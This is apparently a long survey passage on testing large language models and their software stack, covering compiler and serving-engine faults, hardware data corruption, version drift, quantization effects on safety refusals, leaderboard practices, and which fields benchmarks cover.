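CPU–GPU comparisons may miss less than 97% of silent faults overall, because earlier fuzzers already used them and developers had probably repaired many of the faults that such comparisons can find. Seven of the 31 faults were only misleading messages, which would not change a model's answers. Still, 23 of the faults had been in PyTorch for more than three years.

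TransFuzz uses a language model to extract three things from old bug reports: the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the fault and the sign by which developers recognized it. The tool then looks for functions with a similar purpose and has a language model write a matching test for each. Many of these tests raise false alarms, and asking a language model to sort them out hardly helped. Only 31% of the cases it called real bugs were real, compared with 28% if every case had been called a bug. TransFuzz therefore has the model work out why the original behaviour counted as a bug and then check whether the same reason applies to the new function.

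### What the bug reports contain

*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) classifies 308 fixed bugs in frameworks that spread large models over many processors. DeepSpeed accounts for 168 of the bugs, Colossal-AI for 131 and Megatron-LM for 9, which is too few to show much about Megatron-LM. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect results and failed installations. The main causes were misused programming interfaces, wrong configurations, incorrect implementations and missing checks, as when code for several processors failed on a machine with only one.

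Some of these bugs were silent. Colossal-AI, for example, once kept loading the same prompts instead of moving on to new ones. Nearly every cause could produce any of the four most common symptoms, so it is hard to infer the cause from the symptom. Of the fixes, 48% changed no more than ten lines of code.

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of serving engine bugs, with 929 from llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. Errors in the engines' own functions caused 41% of the bugs, incompatible hardware or software 29% and configuration problems 23%. About 65% led to a crash and 13% to unexpected output. Liu and colleagues classify only 1% as "silent error", a term they limit to hidden defects such as converting a damaged model file without a warning. The share is closer to 13% if silent faults include all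 wrong results without an error message.

Even that figure is probably too low, because both studies rely on bugs that somebody noticed and reported. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at 102 cases of unexpected text:

| What was wrong with the text | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 37 |
| Incoherent content | 20 |
| Different answers from different settings or machines, with randomness switched off | 17 |
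| Far too short, or never ending | 15 |
| Endless repetition | 13 |

A user can see most of these problems at a glance. But a fault that lowers a model's accuracy from 74% to 71% produces fluent, slightly worse answers that few users would report.

### Faults in PyTorch's compiler

Compilers often cause faults that go unnoticed, because they replace a program with a faster one that should do the same thing. PyTorch's developers gave high priority to 296 bug reports between April 2024 and April 2025, and 138 of them concerned the compiler. Of these, 57 described a compiled model that gave wrong results, almost as many as described a crash. One fault that gave wrong results kept a model in Ai2's OLMo series from training properly.

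Li and colleagues studied 116 silent compiler faults that developers had confirmed and fixed. In 44, the compiler mistranslated a single operation or a short sequence of them. Another 39 involved memory, 23 arose when the compiler recorded what the program was supposed to do, and 10 had other causes.

The most frequent specific problem, with 25 cases, was mishandling operations that change stored numbers directly instead of making a copy. In 17 of these cases, the compiler failed to track which variables share memory. Suppose x contains −1, −2 and −3, and y refers to the first two of these numbers in the same memory. Removing the minus signs in y should then change x to 1, 2 and −3. A compiler with this bug changes y but not x, so later calculations with x are wrong.

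Existing fuzzers often miss such faults. Li and colleagues ran five of them on the affected PyTorch versions, and together they detected 26 of 77 known faults. They missed all 15 that arose while the compiler was recording the program. Often the fuzzers tested the right operation, but without the extreme value or unusual memory layout that triggers the fault.

Some faults also go undetected because the fuzzers run each compiled program only once. One small model was supposed to return the next number from a list each time it ran. The compiled and uncompiled versions matched for the first four runs, but over six runs the uncompiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and the compiled one 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. The compiler had saved an earlier version of the calculation and wrongly reused it.

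Li and colleagues then used a language model to add known triggers to existing tests. The modified tests revealed 23 new faults. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 and gave 14 high priority.

### Tracing a wrong answer through a serving engine

The cause of an engine's worse answers can take months to find, even after someone notices them. In one case, vLLM lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by nearly 30% without any warning. Some of Gemma's layers should use only a limited stretch of the preceding text, but vLLM had applied this limit to all layers. On a word problem about a food order, the reference software correctly added 15 + 3 + 2 = 20 dollars and got a total of 29 with the fee and tip. The same model in vLLM added 15 + 15 + 15 = 45 and got a total of 100.

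In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 silent errors like this one, 48 from vLLM and 42 from SGLang, and analysed the 70 that developers had already resolved. The errors came from the engine's general code (31%), the code for particular models (26%), fast low-level routines (24%) and rounding (19%). In about half the cases, developers had looked for the cause by comparing the engine with other software.

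Ekka automates this comparison. It runs the same prompts through the engine and a reference, usually Hugging Face's library, and records the activations of every component. A language model then matches the components, which is difficult because the two programs divide the work differently. For example, the reference may have three components that output 1,024, 512 and 512 numbers, while vLLM has one that outputs 2,048. The language model writes a short program that joins the three outputs so that Ekka can compare them with vLLM's single output.

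Like TTrace and Plumbline's gradient check, Ekka must also distinguish faults from rounding. It computes an error ratio for each component:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R\rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R\rVert + \epsilon}$$

X_T is the engine's output, X_R is the reference's output in the same low-precision number format, and Y_R is the reference's output in high precision. The tiny ε prevents division by zero. Suppose a component should return 2.000 and the low-precision reference returns 2.010. If the engine returns 2.012, R = 0.012/0.010 = 1.2, so its error is about as large as ordinary rounding error. If it returns 2.050, R = 0.050/0.010 = 5. Ekka treats values above 1.5 as suspicious. In tests, R stayed below about 1.4 for 99% of the correct components and ranged from 3.1 to more than 1,000 for faulty ones.

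A faulty component spoils the results of the components after it, so Ekka looks for the earliest one from which the ratio stays high. It ignores isolated jumps, which usually come from a mistake in matching the outputs.

Gu and colleagues measured Ekka's accuracy on 17 of the 90 errors. It identified the faulty component 80% of the time in a single attempt, and found 15 of the 17 errors (88%) within five attempts. Each attempt could name three suspects. Two general coding agents that used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did clearly worse. The language model cost about $30 per diagnosis on average, not counting the processors that ran the engine and the reference. Ekka also diagnosed four open errors, and the developers confirmed all four.

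The 17 errors were those the researchers could reproduce. They left out 24 others from their collection that also arose in model code or low-level routines, for example because the model was too large or needed different hardware. Ekka is unsuitable for faults in how an engine handles simultaneous requests, and it depends on a correct reference. Most importantly, somebody has to suspect a fault and supply prompts that show it before Ekka can start.

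### Defective processors

Silent data corruption occurs when a defective processor returns wrong numbers and the hardware's error checks do not catch them. Google reported that this corruption disrupted the training of its Gemini models about every one to two weeks, and Meta counted six such incidents in a 54-day run.

Such faults are too rare to study by waiting for them, so Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) created them deliberately in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Their software flipped single bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications on one GPU while training models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights.

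The effect depended strongly on which bit was flipped. In the 16-bit format bf16, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, which is no worse than rounding. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent, which sets the number's size, gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the finished model's loss.

Faults also did more harm when they occurred during the calculation of the gradients than while the model was computing its predictions, because the gradients determine how the weights change. Faults during prediction mostly caused brief disturbances.

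A common safeguard can make this worse. When a gradient G has a length ‖G‖ above a limit τ, training programs usually shorten it by multiplying it by τ/‖G‖. With τ = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its length. But if a corrupted value makes the computed length infinite, the factor is 1/∞ = 0, and the gradient becomes zero. The weights then move only in the direction left over from earlier steps. In a run on thousands of processors, one corrupted value could waste all their work for that step.

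Altenbernd and colleagues propose monitoring the size of the weight updates and repeating a training step when this size suddenly jumps. They tested the method with faults about once every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps. The table shows the loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps (lower is better):

| Model size | No faults | With faults | With faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
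| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The faults set the models back by about 3,000 to 4,000 training steps. Repeating the suspicious steps removed the damage, and the monitoring slowed training by only about 1%.

However, the experiment favoured the method because the researchers switched the fault off while repeating a step, so the second attempt was always free of faults. A processor with a permanent defect might make the same mistake again, and the step would then have to be repeated on a different processor. The faults were also far more frequent than real ones and affected the most sensitive calculations, so the table does not show how much damage to expect in an ordinary run.

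### Three faults that made Claude worse

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described how faults in serving had degraded its models' answers for several weeks, even though the weights had not changed.

The trouble began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had far more trouble than others.

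On 25 August, a faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU processors caused a different problem. The model occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious errors in program code.

At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in the TPU compiler. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. Whether the fault appeared could also depend on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code worked correctly on CPUs. A workaround for another problem had hidden the fault until Anthropic removed the workaround.

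Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it tried changes on small groups of users first. It says these failed because the evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovered from a single mistake, so the final answer could still be right. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

A benchmark can easily miss such a fault. Suppose the fault lowers the accuracy on affected requests from 80% to 40% (both figures are invented). If it affects 0.8% of requests, the average falls by 0.008 × 40 = 0.32 percentage points. Chance alone typically shifts the score on a 1,000-question benchmark by about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the average falls by 6.4 points, but only a test on the live servers during that hour would show it.

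Anthropic has since switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens and added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the servers that customers use. Of these measures, the continuous tests would help most with a fault like the misrouted requests, because a test on a separate, correctly configured server cannot detect it.

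### Why server load changes the answer

An engine can also give different answers when nothing is broken. Users can usually set the "temperature", which controls the randomness in picking tokens. At 0 the engine always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

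The cause is rounding combined with the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. An engine divides its sums among the processor's cores differently for small and large batches, so other people's requests change the order of additions in one's own. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the two answers then continue from different text.

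Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU with the same batch, and every result was identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers had given for varying outputs, that the processor's cores finish in a random order.

The company then rewrote the relevant routines so that they always add in the same order, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. With the new routines, which were not yet fully optimized, a test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. When the serving engine and the training software computed exactly the same probabilities, reinforcement learning remained stable without the kind of correction that Ettinger and colleagues had needed for Olmo 3.

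### A benchmark score belongs to a model and an engine

Every benchmark score depends on both the model and the software that serves it. Anyone who compared Gemma 3 with a rival on the faulty version of vLLM would have mistaken an error in the engine for a weakness of the model. The risk is especially high for new models because engines need new code to run them. A surprisingly low score soon after a release is a reason to check the engine before drawing conclusions about the model.

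One way to check an engine is to run a few hundred benchmark questions through both the engine and the developer's reference code. It is better to give both programs the same finished text and compare the probabilities they compute for each token than to compare their written answers. Comparing answers would raise many false alarms, since one harmless rounding difference can change everything that follows. If the reference gives the token "Queens" a probability of 50.1% and the engine gives it 49.9%, the difference is probably rounding, but a result of 5% from the engine means something is wrong.

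The size of the harmless variation is less clear. Thinking Machines counted how many different texts the model produced, not whether the answers were right, and both birthplaces given for Feynman are correct. So the experiment does not show how much a benchmark score would change with server load. Testers can measure this by running their own benchmark at quiet and busy times.

The engine serving an online model may also change after the test. The provider can replace a compiler or redirect traffic while the model keeps its name and weights. A test score for Claude Sonnet 4 from July 2025 would have been a poor predictor of the answers that misrouted users got on 31 August.

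## Testing the finished model: which version and which properties

A benchmark score depends on both the serving engine and the weights it loads, and one model name can refer to several sets of weights. "Llama 3.1 8B" may mean the base model or the post-trained one, and other people publish fine-tuned or compressed versions under similar names. Companies that serve models over the internet often sell dated snapshots, which are supposed to stay fixed. They also test internal versions that the public may never get.

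### How far scores move between versions

In Ai2's experiment with its Olmo development model, differences in post-training alone moved the average score by about 8 points. Successive releases can differ by more. On a strict consistency test in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. Settings matter as much as versions. On the same test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low reasoning effort, which limits how much a model writes before it answers, and 67.6% at the highest effort.

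Fine-tuning can change a model's safety even when the new data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also found that measured safety varied surprisingly with trivial changes to the set-up. Some of the same researchers looked more closely in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data, then less common again. By the end, only the smallest model was less safe on average than before fine-tuning, and one of the others had improved.

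Some of the apparent harm came from errors by Llama Guard, the model that judged the answers. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter also replied to unsafe requests with single letters. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone carry out an unsafe request.

Fine-tuning a model for a specialist field does not reliably make it safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports no significant overall safety gain from medical fine-tuning, because some models improved and others got worse. Organizations can take fine-tuned models from public hubs without repeating the original safety training, which *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) calls a supply-chain risk.

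### Compressed copies

People who run a model on a laptop or phone usually use a compressed copy. In a 4-bit copy, each weight is rounded to one of 2⁴ = 16 values, which makes the file about a quarter of its original size. The people who make these copies often check that the model still writes well but assume that it still refuses the same requests.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested that assumption on 45 compressed copies of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine copies, text quality improved or stayed within two points of the baseline, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of those nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular compression methods. In the worst case, refusals fell by 68 percentage points while the quality score rose by 8 points. The score measures similarity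 to a reference text, and since it rose so much when the model lost precision, it is probably a poor guide to quality as well.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. One copy's rate of compliance with adversarial requests was 10.3 percentage points lower than its original's, but it also refused more harmless requests. Another copy became more compliant in a different test, and the third showed no significant change. In the 8-bit copies, the verdicts on 3% to 10% of prompts changed, but the changes went in both directions and cancelled out.

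To find the cause, Kaya added random errors to the weights, as large as the rounding errors from 4-bit compression. Their average effect was close to zero, so the changes depended on the particular rounding errors and not just on their size. This is why the number of bits predicts the changes poorly. Two models that had changed in other 4-bit formats did not change in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the serving engine llama.cpp. In Kadadekar's tests, Q4_K_M changed refusal by less than 3 points.

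Earlier studies of how ordinary compression affects safety also had conflicting results, and most used only English, according to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026). For now, testers have to compare every compressed copy with its original on the same prompts.

### Snapshots that may not stay fixed

With a hosted model, a tester cannot inspect the weights and has to rely on the name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented snapshots that a customer can pin, and only two published a central list of which snapshot each general name currently points to. For example, the name "deepseek-chat" has pointed to several successive models since May 2024. None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to verify that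 the model it served was the one described in its safety evaluation.

Dated snapshots are not fully stable either. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, recorded the configuration label that OpenAI returns with its answers. In 69,600 observations over two months, the label changed for all six model names, including dated ones. A new label may reflect a harmless change in the serving software, so it does not show that the answers got better or worse.

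Testers can check for themselves whether a model behind an API has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and compares the probabilities the service reports for it. The method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning and cost about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. It works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, and it shows only that something has changed, so the tester has to repeat the benchmark to find out whether the change matters.

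### The Llama 4 leaderboard episode

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that the public could not download received a widely quoted score of 1417 on LMArena. On this website, also called Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of the Llama 4 models, reported the score and, in the same sentence, attributed it to "an experimental chat version", but Meta released the weights of the standard version.

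The experimental version ranked second on LMArena. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), it fell to fifth when the site adjusted for length and formatting. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", LMArena wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena changed its policies and added the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Neighbouring models' scores often differed only slightly, so the drop in quality may have been smaller than the drop in rank suggests.

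Meta denied having trained on test sets and said users saw mixed quality because services had not yet set up the models properly. Faults in serving engines could plausibly explain some of the complaints, but LMArena had ranked a different model from the one users had. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

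In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested as many as 27 private versions on the site in one month before the release. Companies could withhold results they did not like. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance typically shifts each score by 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

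A report can avoid this confusion by giving the exact file or snapshot name, the date, the precision, the engine, the system prompt and the reasoning effort. For open weights it can include a fingerprint of the file, which anyone can recompute from a downloaded copy.

### Correctness and robustness

Once the version is settled, a tester can choose which properties to test. Most published tests of finished models check correctness, and a small change to the oracle, the rule for judging answers, can shift their results. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, initially rejected multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". After it began to accept them, Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50. The gap between them shrank from 13 points to 7, although neither model had improved.

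To test robustness, Kelly and colleagues wrote three variants of each question by renaming things, reordering clauses or altering details of a picture. In one set of four spatial questions, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to it, 78 were wrong, compared with only 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. The researchers had checked that all four questions had the same logic and a clear answer. A tester who used only one of the other three would have missed the weakness. Robustness tests are fairly common in research, but Kelly and colleagues found few benchmarks for the strongest models that use variants or repeated attempts, and none that uses both for basic tasks with text and images.

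### Consistency in numbers

Many jobs need several right answers in a row, so a model is less likely to get the whole job right than any single answer. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of getting five right in a row is 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86, or about 86%.

*Humanity's First Exam* sets a stricter rule. It has 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. To pass a group, a model must answer each of the four questions correctly four times, which makes 16 right answers. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and calculated the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct:

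$$p = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

Here c is the number of correct runs, and the brackets stand for the number of ways to choose four runs. There are 15 ways to choose four runs from six. If one run was wrong, only 5 of the 15 choices avoid it, so p = 5/15 = 1/3. The group's score is the product of its four values of p. A model with 6, 6, 6 and 5 correct runs gets 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/3, even though 23 of its 24 answers (96%) were right.

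The table shows the five best models and, for comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, in per cent:

| Model | Right on one try | Right four times on the same question | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |

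The top five models average 85.8% in the last column, where the rule requires 16 right answers. If errors were independent, 97% accuracy on each answer would give a score of only about 61% (0.97¹⁶). The models did much better because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again, and it answers most other questions correctly every time.

Errors on related questions, by contrast, were almost independent. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of single questions correctly four times in a row. If its failures on the four questions in a group were independent, it would pass 0.938⁴ ≈ 77% of the groups, and it actually passed 80.5%. For a strong model, asking four variants therefore reveals more than asking one question four times. Repetition is still worthwhile, because about half of the average shortfall across all 18 models came from questions that a model answered correctly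 only some of the time.

These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one slightly older model had failed. People also got some of the questions wrong. Human testers answered 90.8% of the original ones correctly on a single try, a lower score than the top five models got, and nobody tested people under the 16-answer rule. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks that involve only text.

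### Fairness and privacy

A fairness test changes a personal attribute that should not matter and checks whether the output changes. Zhang and colleagues describe an early tool, Themis, which found discrimination by gender, marital status or race for up to 77.2% of the people in the datasets it examined. With a language model, a tester might submit the same CV under a man's and a woman's name and compare the ratings. Because the model may rate identical CVs differently, the tester should submit each version several times and look for a difference larger than this random variation.

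In its Llama 4 announcement, Meta reported that refusals on debated political topics had fallen from 7% for Llama 3.3 to below 2%, and that unequal refusals were below 1%. The two figures are connected because a model that rarely refuses has few chances to refuse one side more than the other. Popular benchmark collections contain few fairness tests, and a developer's own figure is hard to check without the questions used.

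Privacy tests look for personal or secret information that a model has memorized. A developer can plant a made-up sentence with a random six-digit code in the training data and later ask the model to complete it. A model that has not memorized the code has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it, so a correct completion is strong evidence of memorization. Outsiders cannot plant text, so they must use text they suspect was in the data, which is much harder with closed models, as the contamination audits showed. The published counts include very few privacy tests, and even Kadadekar's broad set of safety tests left privacy out.

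### Security

A security test of a finished model checks whether an attacker can make it do something it should refuse. Testers send harmful requests, both plain and disguised, and count how often the model complies. They also need to send harmless requests that look suspicious, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. For example, anyone who tested only harmful requests would have called Kaya's more cautious 4-bit copy an improvement.

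The result depends on which attacks are used and on who or what judges the answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that changing either the set of unsafe questions or the model that judged the answers could change their conclusions about fine-tuning. A low success rate means only that the tested attacks mostly failed, and a determined attacker will try others.

Developers publish more about safety than about most other properties, apart from correctness. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine companies published safety measurements and six compared versions. Outsiders have less freedom to check these measurements, because six companies' terms of service either restricted benchmarking or could discourage it by prohibiting competitive uses.

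### Efficiency and interpretability

Efficiency tests measure the time, memory, tokens or money a model needs. These figures mean little without accuracy. If one model costs 2 cents per attempt and solves 80% of the tasks, each solved task costs 2/0.8 = 2.5 cents. Another model that costs 1 cent per attempt and solves 50% of them costs only 2 cents per solved task, but it gives more wrong answers, which someone then has to find.

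More computation does not always produce better results. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Hydrogen used an average of 13,775 reasoning tokens per answer and passed 68.9% of the groups, while Gemini 4 Argon used 1,838 and passed 76.6%. Token counts and prices are now easy to find, but they are often published separately from benchmark scores, and token counts from different companies are not directly comparable.

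Interpretability is how well people can understand why a model gave an answer. One test is whether an explanation predicts what the model will do next. If a model says it rejected a loan because of the applicant's income, raising the income in the application should change the decision. A model's written reasoning does not always predict its answer. Kelly and colleagues looked at 132 cases in which models made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model had worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

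Measurements inside the model can also mislead. Refusal is linked to a particular direction in a model's activations, and Kadadekar checked whether compression had disturbed it. The direction was almost the same as in the original in every compressed copy examined (a similarity above 0.97, where 1 is identical), including copies that refused far less. Interpretability research on language models is active, but people mostly use its tools to investigate a model and seldom to test it against a pass mark.

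### How much testing is enough

Testers of ordinary software often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run, because a line that no test has run could contain any fault. Coverage is of little use for a neural network, because nearly the same code runs for every prompt and a single prompt can cover most of it.

DeepXplore, a 2017 tool that found thousands of errors in self-driving systems, introduced neuron coverage as a replacement. It is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold:

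$$NC = \frac{\text{neurons activated by at least one test}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

In a network with four neurons and a threshold of 0.5, one test produces the activations 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and another produces 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Together they activate the first, second and fourth neurons, so neuron coverage (NC) is 3/4. The third neuron might contribute to behaviour that nobody has tested.

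Later studies found coverage a poor guide. Zenan Li and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that tests designed to raise coverage found faults mainly because they searched for adversarial inputs, not because coverage was high. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) and found that test sets with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network towards certain outputs. One reason may be that a neuron can be active in both right and wrong answers, so activating it once does not test everything it contributes to.

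Researchers have since tried coverage on language models. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) activate noticeably different neurons. This difference can help detect attacks, but it does not show that test sets with higher coverage find more faults, and no coverage figure for a language model is yet a good enough reason to stop testing.

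Testers cannot run every test, so they also have to choose among them, and the best choice depends on their purpose. To estimate an average score with fewer questions, *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) used earlier models' answers to pick about 100 representative questions from a benchmark such as MMLU, which has around 14,000. The estimates were off by about 2 percentage points on average. With 100 randomly chosen questions and a true score of 80%, the result is typically off by 4 points through chance alone. But 100 representative questions are unlikely to include a rare failure, and questions chosen from old models' answers may represent a new model less well.

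To find faults, it is better to pick questions that similar models have failed, as Kelly and colleagues did. Accuracy on such questions is a biased estimate of everyday accuracy, so testers should report it separately from accuracy on questions that represent everyday use.

Kadadekar tried a third use, deciding which compressed copies need full safety tests. The method measures how much a copy's refusals have changed in length and in their opening words. It rated 23 of the 45 copies low-risk, which would avoid about half of the full tests, and sent all ten copies with a serious or borderline hidden loss of safety for further testing. However, Kadadekar had tuned the method on these same 45 copies. Even without that problem, detecting ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate of only 72%. The method would also need retuning before use on other models or compression software.

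## Choosing the fields of use, with reasoning as the example

After choosing a model version and a property to test, a tester still has to choose which fields the questions come from, because a model can be consistently good at algebra but consistently poor at contract law. Published benchmarks are the easiest source of questions, but some fields have far more benchmarks than others.

### New benchmarks by field

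For the map of benchmark papers described earlier, Wang had a language model record which fields each paper tests. The table compares January to August of 2024 with the same months of 2026:

| Field | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 270 (16.0%) | 1,128 (19.7%) |
| Healthcare | 174 (10.3%) | 736 (12.8%) |
| Finance and business | 102 (6.1%) | 667 (11.6%) |
| Language and communication | 334 (19.8%) | 647 (11.3%) |
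| Mathematics and formal reasoning | 210 (12.5%) | 528 (9.2%) |
| Law and public policy | 46 (2.7%) | 219 (3.8%) |
| Education | 35 (2.1%) | 149 (2.6%) |

The percentages don't add up to 100 because a paper can belong to several fields and the table leaves out some fields, including general-purpose benchmarks (39.0% of the papers in 2026).

The number of mathematics papers grew 2.5-fold, from 210 to 528, but the number of all benchmark papers grew 3.4-fold. The share of mathematics therefore fell by about a quarter, from 12.5% to 12.5% × 2.5/3.4 ≈ 9.2%.

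Even the fall in mathematics' share of papers could be due to labelling errors. If 3% of the papers in each year had a wrong mathematics label, and all the errors made the share appear to fall, it could really have risen from 9.5% to 12.2%. The number of mathematics papers would still have grown at the same error rate, from at most 260 in 2024 to at least 356 in 2026. The shares for law and education changed by about one percentage point or less, which is too little to interpret.

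Most of these benchmarks are in English. In 2026 the language model found no language other than English in 4,723 of 5,728 papers (82.5%). Use is spreading well beyond English-speaking countries. Japan, Mexico and Brazil were among the countries that rose most in OpenAI's ranking for the first quarter (OpenAI, 2026). A company that plans to serve customers in Portuguese will therefore probably have to write or translate many of its own tests.

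### Tests compared with use

The most detailed public figures on use come from the developers. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Anthropic (2026) sampled Claude conversations from one week in February, and in a second report (2026) sorted conversations from the spring by what Claude had produced.

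| Use | ChatGPT messages | Claude conversations | Closest field in Wang's map, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring or coursework | 10.2% | 12% | Education: 2.6% |
| Writing and editing | 24% (mid-2025) | 15% (documents and reports only) | Language and communication: 11.3% |
| Programming | 4.2% | 35% (all computer and mathematical tasks) | Software: 19.7% |
| Mathematical calculation | 3% | Included in the 35% | Mathematics: 9.2% |

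Education has the clearest shortage of tests. Many benchmarks in other fields use school questions, but they measure only whether a model can answer them. Testing whether a pupil learns from the model's explanation requires pupils to take part.

Writing also has few tests relative to how much people use models for it, especially at work, where it made up about 40% of ChatGPT messages. About two-thirds of all writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change a text the user supplied. Tests may be scarce partly because there is no single correct edit to compare an answer with. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice and ideas as well as tutoring, made up 29% of messages, and most of it has no field of its own in Wang's map.

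Programming looks heavily tested compared with its 4.2% share of ChatGPT use, but lightly tested compared with its 35% share of Claude use. Both figures miss much of the programming that people do with models, because it has been moving from chat windows to coding agents.

A single source can mislead about whether the boom in finance benchmarks reflects actual use. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, business and financial tasks fell from 6% to 3% of Claude's use during the first eight months of 2025. But in February 2026 Anthropic found that automated trading and sales work, which would not appear in a study of chat conversations, had at least doubled their shares of the traffic from other companies' software within three months.

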